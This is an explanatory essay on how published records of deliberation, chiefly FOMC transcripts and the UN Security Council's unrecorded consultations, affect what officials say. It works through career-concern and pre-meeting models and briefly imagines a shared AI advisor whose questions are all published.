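# How publishing records of deliberation changes behaviour: the Federal Reserve's transcripts, the UN Security Council's closed consultations, and AI advisors with a public record

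## What do the Federal Reserve's rate-setters and the UN Security Council put on record?

Some public bodies that decide behind closed doors publish only the decision, while a few later release nearly every word of the discussion. People who expect publication may prepare better, speak more cautiously, or move their important discussions somewhere that keeps no record. Two well-known cases are the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates in the United States, and the United Nations Security Council, whose members negotiate largely in a room without note-takers. How did publication, or the lack of it, affect deliberation in these two bodies? And if several parties shared an AI advisor that published every question they asked it, would they take their important questions elsewhere?

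### The FOMC and its meetings

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) is part of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. Its main instrument is a target for the federal funds rate, the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight. It has 19 members: seven governors, who work in Washington, and the twelve presidents of the regional Reserve Banks. The US president nominates the governors and the Senate confirms them; a full term lasts 14 years. Each Reserve Bank's board appoints its president for five years, subject to the governors' approval. One of the governors chairs the Committee. All 19 members attend and speak, but only 12 vote at any one time: the governors, the president of the New York Fed, and four of the other eleven presidents, who take one-year turns.

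The Committee meets eight times a year. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) describes two of the discussions at meetings under Alan Greenspan, chairman from 1987 to 2006. In the first, on the economic situation, staff presented a forecast and answered questions, and then each member gave a view of the outlook, usually after weeks of gathering information. Greenspan said fairly little in this round. In the policy discussion that followed, a senior staff official set out several alternatives without recommending any, the chairman stated his preference, and the others responded. Members could only partly prepare for this round, because they had to react to the chairman and to each other on the spot.

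Across the 149 meetings of the Greenspan years, discussion of the economy took up about 50% of the words and discussion of policy about 21%. The vote comes at the end and is usually unanimous or nearly so, even when members have disagreed aloud beforehand. Voiced dissent (disagreeing with the chair's proposal in discussion) is therefore more common than vote dissent (formally voting against it), and anyone who sees only the votes misses most of the disagreement.

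The Fed publishes two accounts of what members say. The minutes appear after a few weeks and, according to Federal Reserve History's *Transparency*, set out the discussion without identifying individual participants. The transcripts name the speakers and record nearly every word. For meetings since 1994, staff have produced them shortly after each meeting from an audio recording, with light editing, as the Federal Reserve's *Federal Open Market Committee Transcripts* explains. The Fed releases transcripts after five years, a full calendar year at a time, so the wait is often longer. The 2009 transcripts came out in March 2015, more than six years after that year's first meeting, according to Todd's *A Corollary of Accountability* (2016), a history published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City.

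### Why the Memoranda of Discussion ended in 1976

For forty years from 1936, the Committee's staff wrote a long third-person narrative of every meeting, with members' names attached to their views. It was more detailed than minutes but less detailed than a transcript. In 1964 Representative Wright Patman, then the Fed's most persistent critic in Congress, pressed for these documents, and the Fed opened those written before 1961. It then made a practice of releasing the records after five years. When the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request government documents, took effect in 1967, Fed officials feared that it would force them to release the detailed record sooner. They split the record into a short administrative document, which would satisfy requests, and the full narrative, now called the Memorandum of Discussion and sometimes 100 pages long, which would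 stay closed for five years.

That arrangement lasted until David Merrill, a law student at Georgetown University, asked for the records of the January and February 1975 meetings and sued when the Fed refused. The courts sided with him and ordered the Fed to release any facts in the memoranda that it could separate from opinion and deliberation. A subcommittee proposed a shorter memorandum containing only such facts. Arthur Burns, then chairman, objected that members of Congress would read it and conclude that the Committee did little but look over a few numbers. He also feared that any memorandum would bring new lawsuits. On 18 May 1976 the Committee voted to stop writing memoranda. Governor Philip Coldwell cast the only vote against, both then and when the Committee reconsidered the matter in July.

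The Committee's published reason for ending the memoranda was that the benefits did not justify the "relatively high costs". An internal Fed memo, *Reasons for Discontinuing Memorandum of Discussion in 1976* (Bernard, 1992), quotes this reason alongside what Burns wrote to the Committee in April 1976. Burns stressed the court order, the harm that early disclosure might do, and the senior staff time spent on compliance. Staff put the cost of producing the memoranda at $64,000 a year in 1977. That is a small sum for a central bank, so the lawsuit seems to have been the stronger motive.

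An expanded policy record replaced the memorandum and used phrases such as "a number of members felt" instead of names. Todd notes that the record of the January 1977 meeting ran to 31 pages, while the memorandum for a meeting a year earlier ran to 123. Paul Volcker, then head of the New York Fed and later chairman, told Burns he could live without the memorandum but foresaw the accusation that "we are hiding more than we are revealing". The Fed won the Merrill case in 1981, but its first response to the threat of early publication, five years earlier, had been to stop keeping the document it went to court to protect.

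Between 1977 and 1983, members of Congress introduced four bills to bring back detailed minutes. The House passed one in 1979, but none became law. Fed officials gave the bills qualified support and argued mostly about the delay before publication. Burns told Congress in 1977 that three years was too short to avoid "inhibiting effects" on members. In 1983 Volcker accepted a delay of about four years, which he thought necessary for the "spontaneity of the deliberations".

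### The tapes, and the events of 1993 to 1995

Since the mid-1970s staff had taped the meetings to help them write the minutes. Members believed that staff then recorded over the tapes, which they did, but only after typing up a nearly verbatim text. From 1976 staff kept a copy of that text. Todd relies here on a 2003 history by David Lindsey, a Fed official who took part in the later events, and traces the practice to Burns, who thought the Fed might some day have to write memoranda for past meetings after all. The evidence for that motive is second-hand. Stephen Axilrod, the Fed's top monetary policy staffer until 1986, said he had sought permission to get rid of the transcripts but nobody would give it, because the scandal over President Nixon's tapes had made destroying government recordings a sensitive matter.

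In a December 1992 memo, Bernard told the FOMC that "no official record of the discussion exists" for the spring 1976 meetings at which members debated ending the memoranda. But the Fed had typed transcripts of those debates in its files. Bernard may have chosen the word "official" with care, but nobody who relied on his memo would have guessed that the transcripts existed.

The Fed released the transcripts under pressure from Henry Gonzalez, a Texas congressman who had chaired the House Banking Committee since 1989. He objected that the Fed announced its decisions only about six weeks after each meeting, and that it seemed to leak them, since *The Wall Street Journal* had reported a third of the decisions made between March 1989 and May 1993 within a week. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Banking & Finance* (1993), a bill before his committee would have made the FOMC announce decisions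 within a week and release a videotape and a verbatim transcript within 60 days. Greenspan opposed it. He told the House committee that FOMC members changed their minds by testing ideas on each other and rejecting many of them, which they could not do if their half-formed thoughts would soon be public. He feared that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Gonzalez summoned the governors and presidents to a joint hearing on 19 October 1993 and asked them beforehand to describe any notes or records of the meetings they knew of. On a conference call on 5 October, Greenspan read his colleagues a draft answer that mentioned the tapes and the unedited transcripts. Nobody seems to have noticed, and they went on to discuss whether to revive the memoranda. On a second call, on 15 October, he told them plainly that the tapes and transcripts existed. Edward Boehne, president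 of the Philadelphia Fed, called this "new news" and said members had worked under a different set of rules for some 15 years. Silas Keehn of the Chicago Fed said he would have to rewrite his testimony. Greenspan told them he had learned of the transcripts indirectly a year earlier and had assumed everyone knew, but in his memoirs he wrote that he found out only while preparing for the hearing.

Accounts of the hearing conflict. The Texas Observer (1994), which took Gonzalez's side, reported that no witness told the committee that the Fed kept full transcripts. But Todd quotes Greenspan's opening statement that staff prepared "an unedited transcript" from the tapes and kept it under lock and key. Under questioning, Greenspan was less forthcoming, telling Representative Maurice Hinchey that there was no permanent electronic record and referring to "rough notes". So he did disclose the transcripts,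 but in a way that was easy to miss, and most listeners missed it. The story reached the front pages only after a specialist newsletter picked it up on 22 October and Gonzalez announced an inquiry four days later.

Fed officials looked for a way to avoid releasing the transcripts. Virgil Mattingly, the general counsel, proposed that staff write memoranda for every meeting since 1976 and then dispose of the transcripts. The National Archives, which had legal authority over the documents, had strong reservations about destroying them, and Gonzalez's committee could have subpoenaed them. On 16 November 1993 the FOMC agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year lag, which Greenspan expected the Justice Department to defend. Several members were angry on behalf of predecessors who had spoken in confidence. Governor Lawrence Lindsey said he would have preferred that the transcripts never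 came out.

The Committee found it harder to decide what to publish about future meetings. Members divided evenly between lightly edited transcripts, a revival of the memoranda, and fuller minutes. They also had to decide whether to keep taping at all. Greenspan thought this "the wrong time to turn off the tape", and Gary Stern of the Minneapolis Fed argued that stopping would make the Committee look less open just as it was trying to look more so. The Committee kept taping, and the Fed released the first of the old transcripts in March 1994. That year a subcommittee recommended the same five-year lag for new transcripts, which the Committee adopted as formal policy on 2 February 1995. Greenspan had warned his colleagues that if they set no policy, the House committee might write one for them.

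Hansen and colleagues nevertheless date the change to November 1993, because from that meeting on every member knew about the transcripts and could expect their words to be published. The date is an imperfect dividing line for comparing how members spoke before and after, since some governors had probably known for years. But a Congressman's campaign had forced the change on the Committee, and most members had not expected it.

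The five-year rule for transcripts still stands. Kevin Warsh, who became chair in May 2026, has sharply shortened the Fed's post-meeting statement and set up a task force on its communications. A June 2026 Associated Press report on the plan listed the quarterly economic projections and the press conferences as matters for review, but not the transcripts.

### The Security Council and its kinds of meeting

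The Security Council is the UN body with primary responsibility for international peace and security, and it can impose sanctions or authorise the use of force. Five of its 15 members are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it, except on procedural matters. The veto gives the other members a strong reason to find out what the permanent five will accept before anyone calls a vote.

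Unlike the Fed's rate-setters before October 1993, Security Council members have always known which of their conversations leave a record, and they choose the format accordingly. Formal meetings follow the Council's Provisional Rules of Procedure and may be public or private. Journalists can watch a public meeting, and the UN webcasts it and publishes a verbatim record. Informal consultations are closed gatherings of all the members and have no official record. Sievers and Daws (2026), in *Attendance of the Secretary-General at the Security Council's closed consultations*, trace them to the UN's earliest days. The Provisional Rules do not mention them, because the founders expected the Council to hold only formal meetings. The members have had a purpose-built Consultations Room since 1978, and the UN's daily journal has announced the sessions since 1993, so outsiders know when consultations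 occur but not what anyone says in them.

The private formats differ in ways that are easy to confuse. Sievers and Daws (2019), in *Formal private meeting with OPCW Director-General taps underused Security Council format*, compare a private formal meeting, an informal interactive dialogue and consultations:

| Format | Do the rules of procedure apply? | May the state under discussion take part? | Record |
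|---|---|---|---|
| Public formal meeting | Yes | If the Council invites it | Verbatim, published |
| Private formal meeting | Yes | If the Council invites it | Verbatim, unpublished; the secretariat keeps it and those who took part may consult it |
| Informal interactive dialogue | No | If the Council invites it | None |
| Informal consultations | No | No | None |

The Security Council's monthly review of Syria's chemical weapons shows how the format of a meeting affects who can take part and what is recorded. For years members held the review in consultations, which Syria could not attend. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty body that carries out the inspections, could not attend either, because by custom only UN officials brief in consultations. A UN disarmament official usually spoke instead. In November 2019 the United Kingdom, which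 held the Council's rotating presidency, arranged a private formal meeting. The head of the OPCW gave the briefing himself, the members accepted Syria's request to speak, other UN members could ask to observe from the chamber, and the secretariat made a verbatim record for its files. Participants could check this record, but the public could not read it. The British representative said that she wanted a serious discussion with some transparency, and that an open meeting would have led some members into "playing to the gallery".

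Council members also control who sits in on consultations. In 2010 they limited attendance by UN staff to invited briefers and a few essential aides, after many members complained that the extra people made exchanges stiffer. They sometimes meet with no UN official present. Rebeca Grynspan, a candidate for Secretary-General, said in April 2026 that if elected she might attend consultations in person, at least at first, because she could speak more candidly there. Sievers and Daws point out that the Council would make that decision.

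### An open-record AI advisor

An open-record AI advisor is an AI system that several parties share and that publishes every question and answer, either to all of those parties or to the world. Two governments negotiating a treaty might use one so that each could see what the other had asked and check that both had received the same advice. Its record would keep the exact words, as an FOMC transcript does, but could be published immediately instead of five years later. Anyone who wanted to ask something privately would need a side channel, such as a private AI system or a trusted human expert.

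## Why would a published record change what people say, or where they say it?

Most economic models of this question start from career concerns, the wish to look competent to outsiders on whom one's future standing depends. An FOMC member might hope for reappointment, a job at a bank, or only the good opinion of other economists. Outsiders cannot observe a member's judgement directly, so they infer it from what they can see, and a transcript lets them see more. Members who know this may change their behaviour years before anyone reads the transcript. The models predict different changes, mainly because their assumptions differ about whether members know their own ability and whether outsiders want to judge a member's ability or loyalty.

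### More preparation

In the standard model, which the economist Bengt Holmström published in 1999, a person's output in each period combines ability, effort and luck, and outsiders see only the output. When the person works harder, output rises, outsiders attribute part of the increase to ability, and the person's standing improves in every later period. The extra effort doesn't mislead outsiders in the end, because they expect it and allow for it. But anyone who stops making the effort produces less than outsiders expect and looks less able, so the effort continues.

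Hansen and colleagues apply the model to the FOMC, where the effort is the time members spend studying the economy between meetings. People in the model work until one more unit of effort costs them as much as it will eventually bring in:

marginal cost of effort = Σ βˢ × hₑ / (hₜ + s × hₑ), summed over future periods s = 1, 2, 3 and so on

Here β is the weight people put on the next period relative to this one, hₜ measures how much outsiders already know about the person's ability, and hₑ measures how clearly one period's output reveals that ability. A transcript raises hₑ because readers can judge members' analysis as well as their vote. Every term in the sum then grows, so members prepare more, which is the discipline effect.

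Publication should affect newcomers more than veterans, because hₜ grows with experience. Suppose hₑ is 1, and hₜ is 1 for a newcomer and 9 for a veteran. The first term of the sum, leaving out β, is then 0.50 for the newcomer and 0.10 for the veteran. If publication doubles hₑ, the terms become 0.67 and 0.18, so the newcomer's incentive grows by about twice as much. Hansen and colleagues draw the same conclusion about transcripts, and their statistical test relies on it.

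The formula supports that conclusion only under an unstated condition. A newcomer's incentive to work is always larger than a veteran's, but the *increase* in each term shrinks with experience only where hₜ is larger than s × hₑ. If outsiders know almost nothing about a newcomer, they already rely entirely on the record, however noisy it is, and a clearer record adds little. FOMC members arrive with long careers behind them, and a single meeting reveals little about anyone's ability, so the condition probably holds for the near future, but it is less certain to hold over a long career.

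Members also care about their reputation among the colleagues who hear the discussion. *Committees as Active Audiences* (Swank and Visser, 2023) compares this with their reputation among outsiders, who see only the group's decision. Reputation among colleagues gives members the stronger reason to become informed, and that reason is stronger on larger committees. By that reasoning, much of the pressure on a 19-member committee to be informed exists without publication. A transcript adds to it by letting outsiders see some of what colleagues already hear.

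### Agreeing with what an able person would say

A well-prepared member may still not report what they learned. In the model in Prat's *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), an employer always gains from seeing the consequences of an expert's action, but seeing the action itself can make the expert's advice worse.

In his example, an adviser must choose action 0 or action 1. The world is in state 0 or state 1 with equal probability, and the action succeeds if it matches the state. Half of all advisers are good and half are bad, and they do not know which they are. Each receives a private signal of 0 or 1 about the state. A bad adviser's signal is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in either state. A good adviser's signal is always 1 in state 1, but is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in state 0. An adviser who receives a signal of 1 is therefore more likely to be good, with probability 3/5, than one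 who receives a signal of 0, with probability 1/3.

Suppose first that the employer learns only whether the action succeeded. The adviser's best course is to follow the signal, which is right 5/8 of the time. After a success the employer thinks the adviser good with probability 3/5, and after a failure 1/3. (Prat's paper prints 2/5 for the second figure, a slip that does not affect his argument.)

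If the employer also sees the action and the adviser still follows the signal, an adviser who chooses 1 has a standing of 2/3 if the state is 1, and 1/2 if it is 0. An adviser who chooses 0 has a standing of 0 if the state is 1, since a good adviser would never have made that mistake, and 1/2 if it is 0. Choosing 1 is therefore never worse for the adviser's standing, and it is much better if the state is 1. An adviser with a signal of 0 will choose 1 anyway. The employer can work this out, and so ends up knowing no more about the adviser than at the start. The action succeeds half the time instead of 5/8 of the time.

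This happens when an employer can see what an expert does only if one signal is much stronger evidence of ability than the other. If the good adviser misread state 0 no more than a quarter of the time, instead of half, advisers would follow their signals even in full view. The more likely the employer is to learn the outcome, the more of the action the employer can safely watch, because "conformism is deterred only by the fear of failure". Prat infers that governments should not reveal a decision in preparation until people can see its effects, and he notes that all of the 30 or more countries with open-government codes allow some secrecy while a decision is under way. The five-year lag on FOMC transcripts fits this advice, because by the time the transcripts come out, people know what happened to inflation and unemployment.

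In Prat's model, however, the employer has trouble keeping a promise of confidentiality. Once the adviser has acted, looking at the action can only help her judge him, and it helps most in the cases where he would have given worse advice if he had expected her to look. FOMC members faced this problem in 1993, when Congress wanted to read discussions they had expected to stay private.

Committee members have a further reason to conform. *On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2007) assumes that members do not know their own ability, but that everybody knows able members see the same thing. If two members disagree in public, at least one of them must lack ability, and outsiders cannot tell which. So once the committee has decided, even those who argued against the decision want to show a united front. Visser and Swank's 2005 working paper quotes Schultz, a former Fed governor, as saying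 that members should argue in meetings "but close ranks in public".

A related result is that private committees can be too keen on bold decisions. Suppose a committee is sceptical of change and should approve it only if every member is in favour. Outsiders can then infer from an approval that the members agreed, while a rejection may mean they were split. Members who care enough about their reputations will sometimes approve a change they should reject. Hansen and colleagues cite this work as showing that transparency makes committees conform more. But the work is about a committee that meets behind closed doors, and the 2005 version mentions the effect of transparency only in passing. The same researchers studied publication properly in their later papers on pre-meetings.

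Herding can also produce conformity. An expert who is unsure of her ability may copy whoever spoke before her, to avoid being the only one who turns out wrong. Meade and Stasavage (2004), in *Publicity of debate and the incentive to dissent*, applied a model of this kind to the FOMC, with members speaking in turn, and compared the incentive to dissent in public and in private. Speaking order matters in such a model, and Greenspan usually stated his preference first.

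### Standing out, and playing to those at home

All of these conformity models assume that members do not know their own ability. Hansen and colleagues summarise work by Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), which found that experts who know nothing about their ability drift towards what everyone already believes, while experts who know it well may exaggerate their private information to look sure of themselves.

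In Gilat Levy's model of committees (2007), members know their own abilities. When they vote in secret, weak members can hide their weakness by voting for the conventional option, meaning the one that seems likelier beforehand or needs the least support to pass. Outsiders can't tell from such a decision who voted for what. When votes are published, members have a reason to vote against the conventional option, because outsiders take an unexpected vote as a sign of good information. A public record therefore makes Levy's members more contrarian, whereas it makes Prat's adviser more conformist. However, Swank and Visser note in a 2007 survey of this literature that Levy's secret committee leans towards the conventional option only when its members' information is weakly related. When their information is strongly related, the committee leans the other way.

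Knowing their own ability can also stop people from changing their position. Fehrler and Hughes's *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, which also reports a laboratory test, predicts that members whose discussion is public will vote for whatever their own signal suggested. Weak members do so even when they have come to believe the signal was wrong, because switching between the discussion and the vote would reveal that they are weak. This matches Greenspan's 1993 warning that members could not change their minds freely in front of an audience more closely than the conformity models do.

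Outsiders may be judging loyalty rather than ability. David Stasavage modelled representatives whose voters or governments are unsure whether the representatives share their preferences. A representative may privately know that a compromise would serve the people at home, but take the position they expect because accepting the compromise in public might look disloyal. A public record strengthens this motive because people at home can see the position taken. Economists have found similar effects in bargaining. Fingleton and Raith (2005) showed that negotiators who want a reputation for skill may bargain too aggressively when the people they represent can watch. Perry and Samuelson (1994) pointed out that open negotiations let constituents step in as soon as they dislike how talks are going, which may leave the constituents worse off.

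Stasavage's account suits diplomats better than central bankers. A Security Council ambassador represents a government's interests, and the people reading the record in the capital mostly want to know whether the ambassador defended them. The British representative feared that an open meeting on Syria would lead to this kind of posturing, with some members "playing to the gallery". FOMC members all serve the same public, and they mostly disagree about what is happening in the economy and what to do about it. A regional Reserve Bank president might occasionally posture for a home district, but outsiders mainly want to know whether members are good at the job.

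Experts who want to look able hide their disagreements, so a transcript should show more agreement than there is. Representatives who want to look loyal display theirs, so a verbatim record should exaggerate how much they disagree. Both groups could benefit from unrecorded conversations, which the experts would use to settle on a common line and the representatives to make concessions.

### A model of the meeting before the meeting

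*Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) models where experts talk when their meeting is on the record. Its committee is a simplified FOMC with three members, two governors in Washington and one regional president.

The three members must choose between changing the interest rate and leaving it alone. Leaving it alone is worth zero, and changing it is worth p + μ, where p is negative, so the committee starts out sceptical of a change, and μ is equally likely to be +u or −u depending on the state of the economy. Each member receives a private signal that μ is good or bad. The signal is always correct if the member is smart and random if the member is uninformed. Members do not know which type they are, and each is smart with probability π. The public never learns μ. Each member wants the right decision but also places a weight λ on reputation, which is the probability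 the public assigns to that member being smart.

The paper compares three procedures. Under the closed procedure, the public sees only the decision and the votes. Under the transparent procedure, the public also reads what each member said. The third procedure, which the paper calls "open", has the same public record, but the two governors can first hold a pre-meeting without the president, where they share their signals and agree on what to say. The model assumes his absence because governors work in the same building while presidents work across the country. "Open" is a confusing name for a procedure with a secret stage, so "transparent with a pre-meeting" describes it better.

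Transparency works well here as long as members obey its spirit. Once everyone has spoken, their statements have fixed their reputations, so distorting the decision can no longer help them. They also have no reason to misreport their signals. Since every member might be smart, any one signal is more likely than not to match the others, so reporting it honestly gives a member the best chance of being in the majority. The committee then always makes the best decision for the public, and the public learns as much as it can about each member. Problems arise when members find out beforehand that they are about to disagree.

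### The arithmetic of disagreeing

If half of all members are smart (π = 0.5), a signal is correct three-quarters of the time, because smart members are always right and uninformed ones are right half the time.

All three members are right with probability 27/64 and all three are wrong with probability 1/64, so they agree with probability 28/64. If a particular member is smart, the three agree only when both others are right, which has probability 9/16, or 36/64. So if all three agree, by Bayes' rule the member's reputation rises from 0.50 to 0.5 × 36/28, or about 0.64.

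The probability that a particular member dissents alone is 12/64. If that member is smart, this happens only when both of the others are wrong, which has probability 4/64. The dissenter's reputation therefore falls from 0.50 to 0.5 × 4/12, or about 0.17. The reputation of a member who sides with one colleague against the other stays at exactly 0.50.

When two governors disagree, the president is equally likely to side with either of them. If they speak honestly on the record, each has an even chance of being in the majority, with a reputation of 0.50, or the lone dissenter, with a reputation of 0.17. The average is 0.33. If they meet first and settle on a common line, neither can be the lone dissenter. The president either agrees with them, which gives each a reputation of 0.64, or dissents alone, which gives each 0.50. Their average is then 0.57, as long as the public takes the record at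 face value.

The public will be harder to impress if it knows about this habit. Suppose it expects the governors to report the negative view, against changing the rate, whenever they disagree with each other. (They prefer to report this view because it does the least damage to the decision, as the next part shows.) When both governors report the negative view and the president reports the positive one, the public sees three equally likely possibilities: both governors held the negative view, only the first did, or only the second did. A particular governor's reputation would be 0.50, 0.50 or 0.17 under these possibilities, which averages 0.39. When all three members report the negative view, the governor's reputation is 0.50. The average over the two sets of reports is 0.44.

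For that last case, three negative reports, the 2006 paper's formula gives 0.46 when π is 0.5, and always gives a value below π. Direct calculation gives exactly π. The president's signal alone gives no information about a governor's ability. The governors' joint report rules out only the possibility that both of them held the positive view against the president, and their reputation would have been π in that case too, so ruling it out leaves the average unchanged. The correction raises the governors' expected reputation from 0.43 to 0.44 and does not change the paper's argument.

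| How two governors who disagree behave | President backs what the governor said | President contradicts it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each states an honest view on the record | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| They agree on a line and the public does not suspect | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| They agree on the negative line and the public expects this | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| They agree on the positive line when the public expects the negative one | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

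So governors who disagree gain from a pre-meeting even when the public knows that such meetings happen, as long as what they say there stays secret.

But that gain is matched by a loss to governors who honestly share the negative view, because the public's beliefs must be right on average and so the average governor always ends up at 0.50. These governors could expect 0.60 if the public trusted the record, but only 0.47 if the public suspected a pre-meeting, because their real agreement looks the same as a staged one. They would benefit from proving that they had settled nothing beforehand, but it is hard to prove that an unrecorded conversation never took place.

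### When the pre-meeting spoils the decision

Whether concealing a disagreement harms policy depends on how sceptical the committee is of changing the rate. If u is 1 and π is 0.5, the expected value of μ is −0.5 when one of the three signals is good, +0.5 when two are, and +0.93 when all three are.

If the committee is only mildly sceptical, with p at −0.2, a rate change is worth +0.3 on two good signals and −0.7 on one, so the committee should follow the majority of signals. When the governors split, the president's signal should decide. But if the governors have agreed to report the negative view together, they outnumber the president and the rate stays where it is. Governors split in 37.5% of meetings, and in half of those the president's signal is good, so in nearly one meeting in five the committee fails to make a change that its members' combined information supports. Under the closed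 procedure this would not happen, because all three would pool their signals. With a majority rule, neither decision suggests more agreement than the other, so nobody would gain by misreporting a signal.

When governors split, the negative line loses 0.3 half the time, or 0.15 on average. While the public trusts the record, the line gains each governor 0.24 in reputation (0.57 less 0.33), so they would accept the loss if λ exceeds about 0.63. Once the public expects the habit, the gain shrinks to 0.11 and the threshold rises to 1.35, provided that the public would believe governors who disagreed openly. In this case suspicion does protect policy to some extent, because it roughly halves what governors gain from hiding their disagreement.

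The results are more mixed when the committee is more sceptical. Let p be −0.6, so that a change is worth +0.33 when all three signals are good but −0.1 when only two are. The committee should then act only if everyone is in favour. If the governors disagree, the change is already ruled out, so they can hide the split by all reporting the negative view without affecting the decision. Governors with any concern for their reputation will therefore want the pre-meeting.

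The harm begins once the public realises that a joint negative report may hide disagreement. A joint positive report still looks like real agreement, so governors who disagree can expect 0.57 from a positive report and 0.44 from a negative one. If they report positive and the president is also positive, the committee makes a change that it should not make. Reporting positive therefore loses 0.05 on average, and is worth doing if λ is above about 0.39. They cannot do it every time, because the public would come to expect it and suspect positive reports instead, so in the model they do it in fewer than half of the cases where they disagree.

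Members of a closed committee face a similar temptation, because outsiders who see a change infer that everyone agreed, which gives each member a reputation of 0.64, compared with 0.46 if there is no change. They start to distort the decision when λ is above 0.55, so when λ is between 0.39 and 0.55 the pre-meeting distorts decisions that a closed meeting would get right. The comparison can reverse when members care a great deal about their reputations. A closed committee may then distort its decision whenever any two of the three signals are good, while governors with a pre-meeting do so only when they are split and the president is positive. The corrected formula changes the lower threshold, but it remains the lower of the two for every π between 0 and 1.

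The voting rule can make things worse. If a rate change needs all three votes, it can pass only if the president believes what the governors tell him. He knows that they sometimes claim to agree when they do not. If he discounts their claims enough, he will always vote against a change, so the committee will never change rates, whatever its members know.

These results depend on governors voting the way they spoke. In the mildly sceptical committee, the governors learn the president's view during the formal meeting and then know that a rate change would be right. Only statements affect reputations in the model, so the governors could vote for the change without harming their reputations. Swank and colleagues exclude this by assuming that governors stick to whatever they agreed in the pre-meeting. The assumption is reasonable if a sudden reversal would look bad, as it does in Fehrler and Hughes's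 model, but the 2006 model contains no such penalty.

### Deals that have to survive the formal meeting

*How committees of experts interact with the outside world* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2007), one of their two revisions of the theory that year, gives a short version in which every member attends the pre-meeting. The members speak freely there, reach the best decision, and then support it unanimously in the formal meeting. The public gets the right policy but doesn't learn who thought what, so the transcript makes nobody more accountable. The 2006 version leaves the president out of the pre-meeting, and a pre-meeting that leaves out any member makes decisions using only part of what the committee knows.

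*Is Transparency to no avail?* (Swank and Visser, 2007) gives a fuller treatment, with a committee of any size whose members care about their reputations to different degrees. It adds that a pre-meeting has no rules, so its outcome is harder to predict. A formal committee's voting rule identifies whose vote is decisive, but the outcome of a private conversation may depend on seniority, prestige or the ability to make trouble for colleagues. The paper also points out that members still have to carry out their deal in public, which limits what they can agree to.

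The member who cares least about reputation is the most likely to break a deal made in the pre-meeting, and would do so only to stop a bad decision. A vote against the deal stops it only if the committee needs unanimity, so speaking against it in the discussion can be more effective. Once one member has disagreed openly, everybody's reputation has already suffered, so the others have less to lose by changing sides. If the decisive voter changes sides, the deal collapses. Members can foresee this in the pre-meeting and will avoid deals that are too far from what the public would want.

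Boycotting the pre-meeting is a weaker form of protest. A member who stays away does not learn what the others think, so cannot know whether there is anything to object to. Colleagues can also infer from the absence that the member holds a negative view, and make their deal as if the member had stated it. The absent member goes into the record as the odd one out. In some cases this makes the others more willing to distort the decision, because the public now knows that none of them was the dissenter.

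The 2006 paper concluded that transparency with a partial pre-meeting is typically worse for the public than a closed meeting. Swank and Visser are less certain. They think a public meeting may produce better decisions than a closed one, even when members settle matters beforehand, because it gives an unhappy member a platform. They also think the results are less predictable.

### How far the model fits the FOMC

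Swank and colleagues note two ways in which the real Committee differs from their model. First, its members are not equals. Greenspan dominated the Committee as chairman and often arranged the private talks. A chairman might want a united front to make his Committee look outstanding, but he could also get one through deference, without anyone worrying about reputation. Governors recorded far fewer dissents after 1993, as the model predicts, but either explanation would fit that pattern. Second, the five-year delay in publication makes the 1993 change a small step compared with the model's jump from secrecy to full publicity, so they expect the model to overstate its effects.

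Several other assumptions make pre-meetings easier in the model than in life. The governors' conversation takes no time or effort, never leaks, and is truthful because they all want the same policy. Swank and Visser acknowledge that experts might mislead each other in private too, and suggest that members might then form several separate pre-meetings, each among people who trust one another. The assumption of common goals fits the FOMC fairly well, but the model can't be applied directly to the Security Council, where members want different things and have good reason to mislead each other.

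The delay also weakens the assumption that the public never learns whether the decision was right. Swank and Visser model what happens if it does. Outsiders then judge members by comparing their statements with events, so agreement no longer helps them in itself. With π at 0.5, a member who called the economy correctly has a reputation of 0.67, and one who got it wrong has zero. Members still want to talk beforehand, but now to find out who is likely to be right. A single member's signal is correct 75% of the time, and the majority view of three members 84%. A member who adopts the majority view can expect a reputation of 0.56 instead of 0.50, if the public does not know where the view came from.

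Pre-meetings are harder to arrange under these conditions because members' interests can diverge. Suppose two of three signals are good, but the committee should change the rate only if all three are. Every member's reputation benefits from predicting good times and voting accordingly, but the public interest requires leaving the rate alone. Members who weigh reputation and the public interest differently will disagree about what to say. Some may prefer to stay out of a pre-meeting, so an honest public meeting without one can be stable. Members should therefore have less reason to settle things in advance when the transcript is released after five years than when it is released the same day, though they still have some.

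## Did Fed officials speak differently once their transcripts were to be published?

Researchers can rarely tell whether opening a meeting changes the discussion, because they don't know what was said in the closed ones. They can for the FOMC, because its staff had kept transcripts without most members' knowledge. Anyone can now compare what members said before and after they learned of the transcripts in October 1993.

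The decision to publish the transcripts was what economists call a natural experiment, in which something outside the researchers' control changes one condition and leaves much else as it was. The Fed made the decision under pressure from Congress, not in response to a change already under way in how members talked. The same chairman ran the meetings in the same format for years before and after.

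The experiment has no control group, however. All 19 members knew about the transcripts by the end of October, so researchers cannot compare those who knew with similar colleagues who did not. Anything else that changed at the Fed in the mid-1990s could have produced the same difference between early and late transcripts. The starting date is also imprecise. According to Hansen and colleagues, Presidents Boehne and Melzer and Governors Mullins and Angell found out earlier in 1993. If these four had already begun to guard their words, the before-and-after difference would look smaller than it was.

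### Counting disagreements by hand

The economist Ellen Meade read the transcripts of the 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997 and recorded how each participant responded to Greenspan's interest-rate proposal. She coded the 1,205 stated preferences as −1 for a lower rate, 0 for agreement and +1 for a higher rate. She also coded members' views on the "bias", the Committee's signal of which way it might move next.

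Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, reported that 34% of non-voters and 28% of voters spoke against Greenspan's rate proposal, but she corrected the figures to 19.3% and 11.8% after two other economists pointed out an error. Voters formally dissented in 7.5% of their votes, so they still disagreed more often in discussion than in their votes, but by much less than the original article suggested. Meade suggested that members may hold back from dissenting because they think frequent dissents would weaken the Fed, or because they feel they should support a chairman who has to defend the decision in Congress. She also suggested that they may speak up to influence the next decision instead of the current one.

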